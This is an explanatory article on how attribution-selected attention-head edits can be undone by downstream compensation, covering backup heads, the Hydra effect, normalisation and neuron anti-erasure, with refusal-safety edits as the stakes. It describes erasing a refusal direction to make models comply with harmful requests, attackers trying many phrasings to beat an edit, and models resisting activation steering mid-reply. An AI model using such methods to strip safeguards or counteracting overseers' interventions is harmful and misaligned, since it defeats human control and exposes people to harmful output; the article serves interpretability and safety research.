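# Whether Downstream Compensation Undermines Attention-Head Edits Chosen by Attribution

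## What attribution measures and what an edit to a head changes

In language model research, attribution means scoring a part of a model by how much it contributes to a chosen output. Much of this work concerns attention heads, small units that move information around inside the model. A large model has hundreds or thousands of them. Engineers use the scores to decide which parts to change. If a few heads supply most of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, strengthening them looks like an easy way to make the model safer while leaving its other abilities mostly unchanged.

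Later layers take a head's output as part of their input, so editing the head also changes what they do, often in a way that cancels part of the edit. This is usually called compensation or self-repair, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named one form of it the Hydra effect. Researchers disagree about how much it matters. Some think it undermines head-level edits, while others think it is too partial to do so. A more recent view is that later layers were already working against the head beforehand, so much of the apparent compensation is not a response to the edit. The dispute depends on distinguishing what a head itself adds to the output from how the output changes when the head changes.

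### From tokens to logits

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in the form most interpretability researchers now use. Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum that starts as the token's own vector. Every layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. Layers never overwrite the sum, so a later layer can delete something only by adding its negative.

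Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network). The attention part consists of several heads. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix, takes a weighted average of the results across positions, multiplies that average by a second matrix, and adds the product to the stream. The weights determine which earlier tokens the head draws on, so researchers describe heads as moving information from one token to another. The MLP works on each position separately and adds its own vector to the stream. Heads in the same layer do not depend on one another, so one can treat each as a separate term in the sum.

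At the last position, after the last layer, the stream is therefore

z = token's starting vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs.

The model then rescales z. In the common version it divides by σ, the root mean square of the entries of z, so that the vector always has about the same size. Finally it compares the result with a list of vectors, one per token in the vocabulary, called the unembedding. Writing w for the unembedding vector of some token (with a learned scaling folded in), the token's score is

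logit = (z · w) / σ.

A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities.

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Researchers who study this task usually track the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this logit difference is the natural unit for a transformer, because each component adds to it. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the difference, whatever the rest of the model is doing. Probability is a less consistent measure, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But when the wrong answer is ahead, an edit that just damages the model will lower that answer's logit, so the logit difference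 can make the damage look like an improvement.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

These terms come from causal inference. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin that may itself affect the disease. The drug's total effect is its effect when patients take aspirin as they please. Its direct effect is its effect when aspirin intake is held fixed. In the version Pearl calls natural, each patient's intake is held at what it would have been without the drug. This is difficult to measure in people because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. It is easier in networks because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers know a network's whole causal structure and can rerun the same prompt with any internal value changed.

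Write Y for a logit, x for the prompt, h for a head's normal output on that prompt and h′ for a replacement. Let M stand for all the other components. The expression do(H = h′) means overriding the head's output with h′, regardless of what the head would have computed. Then:

- Total effect = Y(x; do(H = h′)) − Y(x). The head changes and everything after it recomputes.
- Direct effect = Y(x; do(H = h′, M = M(x))) − Y(x). The head changes, while all other components keep the values they had in the unedited run.
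- Indirect effect = Y(x; do(H = h, M = M′)) − Y(x). The head keeps its normal output, while the other components take the values M′ that they had after the edit.

Ablating a head means replacing its output, running the later layers with that replacement, and reading the new logit. The resulting change in the logit is, by definition, the head's total effect.

The direct effect takes one step of algebra. If only the head changes, then z changes by h′ − h and every other entry in the sum cancels. With σ also fixed, the logit moves by

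((h′ − h) · w) / σ.

For h′ = 0, this is −(h · w)/σ. The quantity (h · w)/σ is the result of passing the head's output through the unembedding as though it were the whole stream, so a single run of the unedited model gives the direct effect of every head. This method is called direct logit attribution. When researchers say a head has "a direct effect of 0.5", they mean that (h · w)/σ is 0.5, which is the amount the head's own output contributes and that removing it would take away.

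The algebra assumes that σ is fixed, but a real edit changes it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by a similar projection that isn't divided by σ. It does not assume that the scores of several heads add up to the effect of editing them together, because normalisation and later layers can both respond nonlinearly.

A more basic limit is that only a component that writes at the final position can have a direct effect on the next token. If a head marks the second "John" as a repeat at that word's position, its direct effect on the answer is zero, however much the answer depends on the head, because some other head has to carry the mark forward. Pearl describes a similar case, in which a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works for that patient only alongside aspirin. If we hold the aspirin at its untreated level, which is none,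 the drug appears to do nothing.

Ablation does detect such heads, but it requires a separate evaluation for every head in the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that Michel and colleagues tested all 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, this way in 2019 and found that most of them mattered little. For larger models, many researchers use gradient-based attribution, which approximates the result of ablation much faster.

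### Removing, rescaling and steering

An engineer can edit a selected head in several ways. In the table, a is the head's direct contribution to the logit in the unedited run, and the last column assumes a fixed σ.

| Edit | The head's output becomes | Change in its direct contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zero | −a |
| Mean ablation | its average over a set of prompts | average contribution − a |
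| Resample ablation | its value on another prompt | contribution on the other prompt − a |
| Rescaling by a factor k | k times the normal output | (k − 1) × a |
| Head steering | normal output + a chosen vector v | (v · w) / σ |

The last column is simple arithmetic. Halving a head removes half of its direct contribution, and doubling it adds the full contribution again. The total effect does not necessarily scale linearly too.

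The first three rows all count as removal, but they remove different things. A head's output can be split into its average and its variation from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation removes both, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. Resample ablation substitutes a value from another text, which may be unrelated or carefully chosen. For example, to find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest copying values from "The Louvre is in", which changes only the landmark.

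All three methods replace a component's output with some value, because a transformer has no null value that would switch the component off, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls even zero arbitrary from the model's perspective, since there is no reason to expect a head's resting state to be zero.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of replacing a head's output. The replacement deletes information about the prompt, which is what the experimenter wants. It can also insert false information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing. To estimate its size, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage and compared it with the usual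 methods on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model often used as a test case. For the median component, the best constant caused 11 percent of the harm that zero ablation caused, 33 percent of the harm from mean ablation and 18 percent of the harm from resampling. Since the best constant deletes just as much information about the prompt as the other replacements do, most of the measured importance of a typical component in that model came from the replacement value.

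The choice of replacement does not always matter this much. *Through the Looking Glass* found that removing the parts a prediction depended on broke it at similar rates under all three methods, within seven percentage points. When only those parts were kept and everything else was replaced, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases under zero replacement but 3 percent under resampling. The higher rate is misleading, because zero replacement also removed components that had been pushing against the answer. The two sets of results are probably compatible. Most components matter little to any one task, so the effect of replacing them depends mainly on how unusual the replacement is, while almost any replacement of a component that carries the answer will damage the prediction.

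*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts removal and steering on a single scale. It uses pairs of prompts, one with a true statement and one with a matching false statement, and records how strongly a unit fires on each. The unit's normal value counts as a dose of +1, its value on the opposite statement as −1, and the midpoint as 0. Suppose a unit takes the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Replacing its value with the midpoint, 2, removes the difference between true and false. On the true statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which steers the unit well past its value for "false" instead of turning it off. Most of the units in the study are single neurons, whereas a head's output has many dimensions, but the same thing can happen along any of those dimensions. Two papers can also ablate the same component and report different amounts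 of compensation, because the dose depends on the prompts and was not chosen by the experimenters.

### Measuring compensation

One would expect removing a head to cost at least its direct effect. The head's own contribution disappears, and so does anything useful that later layers would have built from it. Compensation is the name for cases where the loss comes out smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

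compensation = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model compensated for 0.3 of the 0.5 lost.

If the logit had fallen by 0.8 instead, the formula would give −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage rather than negative repair, because later components depended on the head's output and did worse without it. For a head that directly lowered the correct token's logit, the signs flip, and ordinary compensation is negative.

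In the terms used above, the formula is total effect minus direct effect, which is the indirect effect when σ is fixed. Because this is a net figure, a head whose removal breaks one later component and activates another can score close to zero, just like a head whose removal causes no downstream response.

Some compensation comes from the final normalisation step rather than from a later head or MLP layer. Removing a head usually makes the final vector z a little shorter, so σ shrinks, and dividing by a smaller σ enlarges everything that is left. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the rescaling boosts the remainder by 2 percent. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit drops by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even with every other component frozen. Rushing and Nanda found that this happens in practice. It is one reason to be wary of saying that models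 "repair" themselves, since the normalisation step would do the same for any vector of that size.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, use the formula to account for the full change in score after an edit. They take the original score and subtract the direct contribution that the edit removes. The result, which they call the no-response baseline, is the score the model would have if nothing else changed. The gap between that baseline and the actual score after the edit is the total compensation. They divide this gap among heads that normally suppress the answer, all remaining heads and MLP layers, and the change in normalisation. These parts add up to the total to within a few thousandths of a logit. The method also works for edits milder than removal. To take away a fixed amount of contribution, they zero heads in order of rank and scale down the last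 one to reach that amount.

Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model, at very low precision, which damages the heads but leaves them running. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the ten heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54. A forecast based on attribution scores would have overestimated the drop by a factor of about three. They deliberately chose a poor way of rounding the weights, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary compression, but it is a clear example of a large internal loss with a much smaller effect on the output.

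### Refusal, and what an engineer needs to know

Choosing between "Mary" and "John" comes down to two logits. Refusal is a whole reply, so researchers need a stand-in for it, and the usual one is the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, run a chat model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the residual stream for each set at a given layer and token position, and subtract:

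r = mean over harmful requests − mean over harmless requests.

They try many layers and positions and keep the vector, r, that controls refusal best. Adding r to the stream at one layer makes models refuse harmless requests. Erasing r, by subtracting each vector's component along it, makes them comply with harmful ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) follows the same recipe with 450 prompts of each kind.

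Arditi and colleagues apply the erasure at every layer and every position, so if a later head writes along r to compensate, that is erased too. Removing one head doesn't restrict what later heads write, so they can still compensate. Success with the refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that an edit to a few heads would succeed.

Scoring heads by how much they write along r measures their direct effect on a marker partway through the network, and several layers still lie between that marker and the reply. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, the two directions had a cosine of 0.16, so they were nearly unrelated. A head could therefore matter a great deal for recognising that a request is harmful and still score low on r.

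The crudest test of whether a model refuses looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". It detects rote refusals but doesn't show whether a reply without those phrases is harmful, or even coherent. The more common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A second model usually judges the replies.

Suppose an engineer ranks the heads of a chat model by their contribution to refusal and doubles the output of the top ten. The ranking describes the unedited model, but the engineer needs to know whether the replies change once the later layers have responded to the edit. That requires measuring the total effect, preferably on the replies and not just on r. The effect may also vary with the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that results of this kind hold for the prompts tested and don't support claims about others, which matters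 because safety engineers worry about prompts that nobody thought to include.

How well an edit holds up also depends on the attacker's access. A black-box attacker can only send text, while a white-box attacker has the model's weights and can change them or remove the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text. When Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, so that no component could write along r, the attack success rate was 22.6 percent with the default system prompt and 79.9 percent without it. Doubling ten heads might hold up well against black-box attackers, but anyone with the weights can undo the edit by halving those heads.

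## The case that compensation undermines head-level edits

An engineer who picks heads by attribution assumes that editing a head that contributes a lot to a behaviour is a good way to change that behaviour. But if later layers compensate by restoring most of what an edit removes, removing even the highest-scoring head in the model could change almost nothing. The problem may be worst for the heads that matter most, since McGrath and colleagues concluded that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. A safety edit could therefore target heads with high attribution scores and still have little effect when the model is used.

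The main evidence comes from two studies of ordinary next-word prediction, so the step from there to safety rests on argument.

### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first known case is the Mary-and-John task, which researchers call indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to find all the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for it. The model has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. They worked backwards from the logits and found 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the last position, where it turns attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

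Wang and colleagues checked whether the name movers copy names by calculating what each would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Two other heads, called negative name movers, make the name they attend to less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

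Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers to see whether they had missed any similar heads, replacing each output with its average over sentences about three unrelated people. The margin between the two names, normally 3.56 logits, fell by only 5 percent, although removing these heads should have wrecked the task. When they measured direct effects again, heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They picked out eight and called them backup name movers.

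The eight heads are a loose group. Wang and colleagues describe their cutoff as arbitrary, and only four of the heads closely resemble name movers. Two of the eight cannot respond to the removal at all, because they are in the same layer as the earliest name movers and receive the same input whether or not those heads are there.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment while testing a method for finding backup heads. They used zero ablation and mainly one sentence template, so their figures differ somewhat from the originals. The table gives direct contributions to the margin, in logits. The first three rows don't add up to the last because MLP layers also contribute.

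| | Unedited model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin between the names | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The direct effects predict a drop of 2.52 in the margin, which would leave the model close to guessing between "Mary" and "John". The margin actually dropped by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, so "Mary" went from about 13 times as likely as "John" to about 10 times as likely.

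The backup heads restored 1.11 logits of the loss and the other heads 1.17, so the backups accounted for slightly less than half of the compensation. The negative name movers probably account for some of the rest. Wang and colleagues saw them weaken after the removal, and one switched to supporting the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues go further and interpret the compensation on this task as opposition that already existed in the unedited model.

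Gong and colleagues also compared removing heads separately with removing them together:

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing both groups of heads does 1.9 times the damage expected from the losses measured when each group is removed separately. Each group compensates for the loss of the other, so testing one head at a time underestimates the effect of both. Even with all eleven heads removed, the model chose the right name 71 percent of the time.

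For an engineer, the comparison between the two groups is more worrying. The name movers contribute over four times as much as the backups in the unedited model, yet removing either group lowers performance by about the same amount. Per head, the name movers score about twelve times as high, but removing them lowers performance only about twice as much. The ranking still holds in this case, but the scores are a very poor guide to how much an edit will achieve.

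Milder edits have the same problem. Halving the output of the name movers should have lowered the margin by about 1.26 logits, but the drop was only 0.14. Gong and colleagues also checked that the backup heads were causing the recovery. With the name movers removed, holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found a similar pattern in tiny transformers trained to sort lists of numbers. Some early components had high gradient scores, but removing one lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the expected damage, but divides by the average loss from one component, not by the sum of the losses, so the figure isn't comparable with the 1.9 above. Accuracy can also exaggerate the contrast. A model may lose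 much of its margin and still sort a list correctly, then fail after one more small reduction, even if no later component responded to the removals.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues also found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

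Their prompts were 1,209 factual statements with the last part missing, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they recorded the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP layer on the logit of the model's top answer. They then applied resample ablation to each layer in turn, using 15 alternative prompts to reduce noise, and measured the direct effects of the later layers again. The compensation for a layer on a given prompt is the sum of the changes in the later layers' direct effects.

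For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was gone. For the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

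McGrath and colleagues also tested how well a layer's direct effect predicts the compensation for removing it. The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92 percent of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the effect it restored. In every layer after the thirteenth, the fitted line fell short of full compensation. Nearly all of the compensation at layer 23 came from a reduction in the MLP layers' opposing effect, and little came from attention layers taking over.

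It is unclear why training would produce compensation. A deployed model never loses a layer, so being able to compensate for a lost one seems like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can tolerate such damage.

The study covers one model and one kind of task, factual recall. It replaces whole layers, a much bigger disturbance than editing a few heads, and does not examine refusal or any other safety behaviour.

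### Self-repair and erasure

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate two ways in which removing a component can leave the output unchanged. One component passes on its input, u, as a signal x. A later component sees both and adds something of its own, f, so that the output is

y = x + f(x, u).

An experimenter then sets x to zero. The output stays the same if f follows either of these rules:

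- **Erasure:** f = −x. The later component always cancels the signal.
- **Self-repair:** f = 0 while x = u, and f = u otherwise. The later component does nothing until the signal goes missing, then supplies it.

Suppose u is 3. The results are:

| | f before | Output before | f after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Under both the erasure and self-repair rules, removing the signal has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of zero, so the standard formula gives a compensation of 3 in both cases and can't distinguish them. Under erasure the signal never affected the output, whereas under self-repair it did, and something else took over when the signal was removed.

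The difference should matter to an engineer who wants to strengthen a head. If x doubles to 6, an eraser cancels all 6 and the output stays at zero. A backup that becomes active only when a signal is missing would presumably leave the doubled signal unchanged. The toy model was built for removal, so applying it to amplification is an extrapolation, but it suggests that backup heads mainly undermine edits meant to delete a harmful behaviour. Erasure could also undermine edits meant to amplify refusal.

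### From compensation to unreliable safety edits

Rushing and Nanda found that compensation for a single head varies greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeds the original effect, so no single correction to an edit's strength will work. If later layers always cancelled 70 percent of an edit, an engineer could compensate by making it a little over three times as strong.

Suppose an edit directly adds 2 logits in favour of refusing, and later layers cancel half of that on average, leaving an average gain of 1 logit. Suppose also that the model needs an extra 0.8 logits to refuse each harmful request in a test set. If later layers cancel exactly half every time, the model refuses every request. If they cancel everything on half of the requests and nothing on the rest, the average gain is still 1 logit, so an engineer looking only at the average would miss that the model answers half of the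 harmful requests.

Compensation is a bigger problem when there are attackers, because they choose the prompts and can keep trying. If compensation defeats an edit on one phrasing in a hundred, an attacker who tries a hundred independent phrasings has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works. A small test set could easily contain no such phrasing.

Checking only the edited heads won't reveal compensation. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, those heads contributed exactly zero, which looks like complete success unless one also checks the model's answer. They warn that a behaviour can seem to be gone while the model still produces it by another route.

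A model can also counteract an edit over the course of a reply. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, pushed models off topic by adding an unrelated concept to the residual stream at every token. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the steering pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then said it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation with the steering still on. Recoveries like this occurred in 3.8 percent of its replies and in fewer than 1 percent for each of four smaller models. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised its rate to 14.8 percent.

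McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same tendency could interfere with steering meant to make models safer. A black-box attacker could add a similar instruction to a prompt. But the study steered towards irrelevant topics, and a model may be much less likely to correct a refusal. The recoveries also depended partly on the model reading text it had already generated. When an unsteered model continued from an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases. Correcting earlier text is a different process from later layers compensating for a head while the model computes a single token.

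The case against head-level safety edits therefore depends on refusal behaving like name copying or factual recall, which none of these experiments tested. If it does, compensation would sometimes help the defender. An attacker with access to the weights might delete the heads that contribute most to refusal, but backup heads could keep the model refusing, much as GPT-2 small kept answering "Mary".

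## The case that compensation is too incomplete to defeat them

Researchers found both the backup heads and the Hydra effect on narrow tasks, and the Hydra experiments removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda studied the effect of removing a single head on ordinary text. They found compensation in every model they tried, but on average it restored only part of the loss. They also thought this was less of a problem for attribution than it sounds, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after losing a large part of their measured effect.

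### One head at a time on ordinary text

The study covers models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families and Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta. None of them had been trained to refuse requests. The text came from The Pile, the general text collection used to train Pythia, with a million tokens for most models and fewer for the rest. At each token, Rushing and Nanda recorded every head's direct effect on the logit of the actual next token. They then replaced one head's output with its output on an unrelated passage and recorded the new logit. The replacement usually has a direct effect near zero, so the swap removes nearly all of the head's direct contribution.

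Most heads contribute little at most tokens, so an average over all the text would mostly measure noise. For each head, the main comparison therefore used only the 2 percent of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest, or 20,000 of the million tokens.

For many later-layer heads in all these models, the logit fell by less than the head's direct effect, but it still fell noticeably.

The amount of compensation can vary widely from token to token, which averages don't show. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads looked partly compensated on average, but for some tokens the rest of the model restored almost nothing, and for others it restored more than the head had contributed, so removing a helpful head made the correct word more likely. A third head had large direct effects that showed no clear relationship to what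 happened when it was removed, perhaps because the model compensated for it almost completely. An engineer using attribution would select this third head, but editing it might achieve almost nothing. The four heads were hand-picked, so the plots don't show how common such heads are.

McGrath and colleagues had seen a similarly weak relationship in some layers. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic and that single heads would behave more predictably, but this turned out to be wrong.

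### Compensation from normalisation

The part of the compensation that comes from normalisation is easiest to calculate for a head with no later heads or MLP layers after it. Write σ′ for the normalisation factor once the head is gone. Then:

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect

The first term is the boost that a smaller divisor gives to the existing logit. The second is the loss of the head's contribution, which the new divisor also rescales. In the earlier example, with a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio σ/σ′ of 1.02, the terms are 0.30 and −0.51. They sum to −0.21, so normalisation alone restores 0.29 of the 0.5.

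The boost depends on the size of the whole logit, however little the head contributed. If a head contributed only 0.2 and its removal changed σ by the same ratio, the logit would rise by about 0.1. This can cause overcorrection, which seems to happen in practice. In Pythia models, only normalisation comes after the heads in the last layer. Zeroing one of those heads in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct word's logit even when the head had been supporting that word.

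σ tends to shrink because a head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when several components favour the same word. Taking the output away then makes the stream shorter. For another last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, σ shrank in 91 percent of cases under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and every case under zero ablation.

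Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. This estimate is rough. The percentage was enormous on some tokens, so they capped each one between 0 and 100 before averaging, and they advise treating the result as a sign that the mechanism exists. The average could mean that normalisation restores about 30 percent of the effect on every token, or that it restores all of the effect on three tokens in ten and none on the others.

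Later estimates are lower. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked to normalisation, and Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance when normalisation was frozen. Part of the disagreement probably comes from which output each study measures. A 2 percent boost adds 0.3 to a logit of 15, but only 0.05 to a margin of 2.57 between "Mary" and "John". Studies that track a margin between two plausible answers will therefore usually find a small role for normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, for example, Gupta and colleagues found that normalisation never added more than 0.21 logits to the margin, however many heads they removed.

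Normalisation also distorts the attribution scores themselves. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of calculating a head's direct effect in GPT-2 small. Ordinary direct logit attribution keeps σ fixed, while the other method subtracts the head's output from the final stream and lets σ adjust, with all other components still frozen. The results differed by 49 percent of the average effect. After they fine-tuned the model to use a constant in place of σ, which made its predictions only slightly worse, the discrepancy disappeared. A forecast based on attribution can therefore be badly wrong even if no later head or MLP layer responds.

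### Neurons that stop cancelling

MLP layers compensate too, partly through what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Each of an MLP layer's thousands of neurons adds a vector to the residual stream. Some neurons cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so once the head is removed. If a head adds 1 to the correct word's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.3.

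McGrath and colleagues had seen this in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. They began by removing a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. For each of the tokens where that layer compensated most, they found the neuron responsible for the largest share of the compensation. This neuron had typically been lowering the correct word's logit, and it lowered it less once the head was removed. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so measuring only entire layers would miss the neurons that lower it.

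Rushing and Nanda ran a similar test on one head in each of four models. In Llama-7B, the top neuron made up for 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. That is a large share for one of the layer's 11,008 neurons, but the top neuron is by definition the one that changes most on that token, and the largest of thousands of changes will tend to be big. They point out that the top neurons together can account for more than the whole effect, because many others shift slightly in the opposite direction. They suspect that about 40 percent of the layer's neurons change by amounts that matter when added up.

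The neurons that contribute most to compensation also vary with the prompt. For the head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined, so an engineer probably couldn't prevent the compensation by disabling a few neurons along with the head.

### Why partial compensation may not hide the important heads

Suppose a typical head has an effect of 0.02 logits and one unusual head has an effect of 2. If the rest of the model compensates for 70 percent of the unusual head's effect when it is removed, its measured effect falls to 0.6, which is still 30 times the typical head's. Rushing and Nanda make this argument about circuit discovery, the search for the small set of components behind a behaviour. A researcher doing circuit discovery only needs to decide whether each component belongs in the set, so even a large error in its measured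 effect may not change the answer.

More recent work supports the premise that heads differ greatly in importance. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling most heads in the middle layers of Llama-3 barely affected its performance, while a small number had far higher scores. *Representations in Motion* (2026) describes an experiment that copied head outputs from one run of a model into another. Copying the outputs of a handful of the highest-ranked heads reproduced most of the change in behaviour, but copying those of the same number of random heads did almost nothing.

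However, later layers were free to respond in both experiments, so the scores already include any compensation. They show that few heads still matter after compensation, but some of the heads near zero could be important ones whose loss the model made up for. Rushing and Nanda accept that their argument fails when compensation is complete, and that compensation can put borderline heads on the wrong side of the cutoff. Their argument also doesn't help with backup heads, since Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head under any method that scores heads individually in the unedited model.

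How completely a model compensates may depend on its size. Gupta and colleagues removed name-copying heads from six Pythia models, aiming to take away a similar amount of direct contribution from each, and measured the damage on 2,000 new prompts. The last column of the table shows the share of the removed contribution that the rest of the model made up for.

| Model | Direct contribution removed (logits) | Change in margin (logits) | Compensation |
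|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

On this task, the three smallest models overcorrected, which counts against the claim that compensation is usually partial. The three largest restored between a third and a half of the loss. All six were trained on the same data in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain the pattern, though there is only one model of each size. In the 12B model, preventing the main backup heads from changing raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, so these heads still compensated substantially, but other changes seem to have offset much of their effect. The trend might not continue in today's leading models, which are far larger than 12B.

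### Why models would compensate at all

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was a purposeful behaviour, but the normalisation result made them doubt it. They warn that much of what looks like repair may be an uninteresting by-product of putting the model into internal states that no prompt would produce. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs σ the most, or freezing normalisation during the experiment. Li and Janson's work on spoofing, published later that year, gives a concrete reason to take the warning seriously.

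Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that shows how easily an edit can create an unnatural state. Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues found states outside the natural range with three common intervention methods. Such states can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But they can also activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, and change its behaviour in ways that may appear only in untested contexts. For a researcher, this is a source of measurement error. It is a bigger problem for an engineer who deploys an edited head, because the model may be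 in an unnatural state every time someone uses it.

Rushing and Nanda's more speculative explanation is iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a rough estimate of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. Suppose an early layer writes a signal that the next word should be a name from earlier in the text, and several later heads can respond to it. The first of these heads copies the name and writes something that stops the others from copying it. If that head is missing, the signal is still there and a later head copies the name instead.

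Rushing and Nanda offer some evidence for this. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also copy names in ordinary text, so they may just be name-copying heads that come later in the model. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads started copying names on the Mary-and-John task too. Some heads also wrote less when their own output was added to their input, though others wrote more. For one head in GPT-2 Medium, the reduction grew as Rushing and Nanda scaled the added output from one to three to five times its normal size. An engineer who amplifies a signal early in a model might therefore weaken a later head that writes the same signal.

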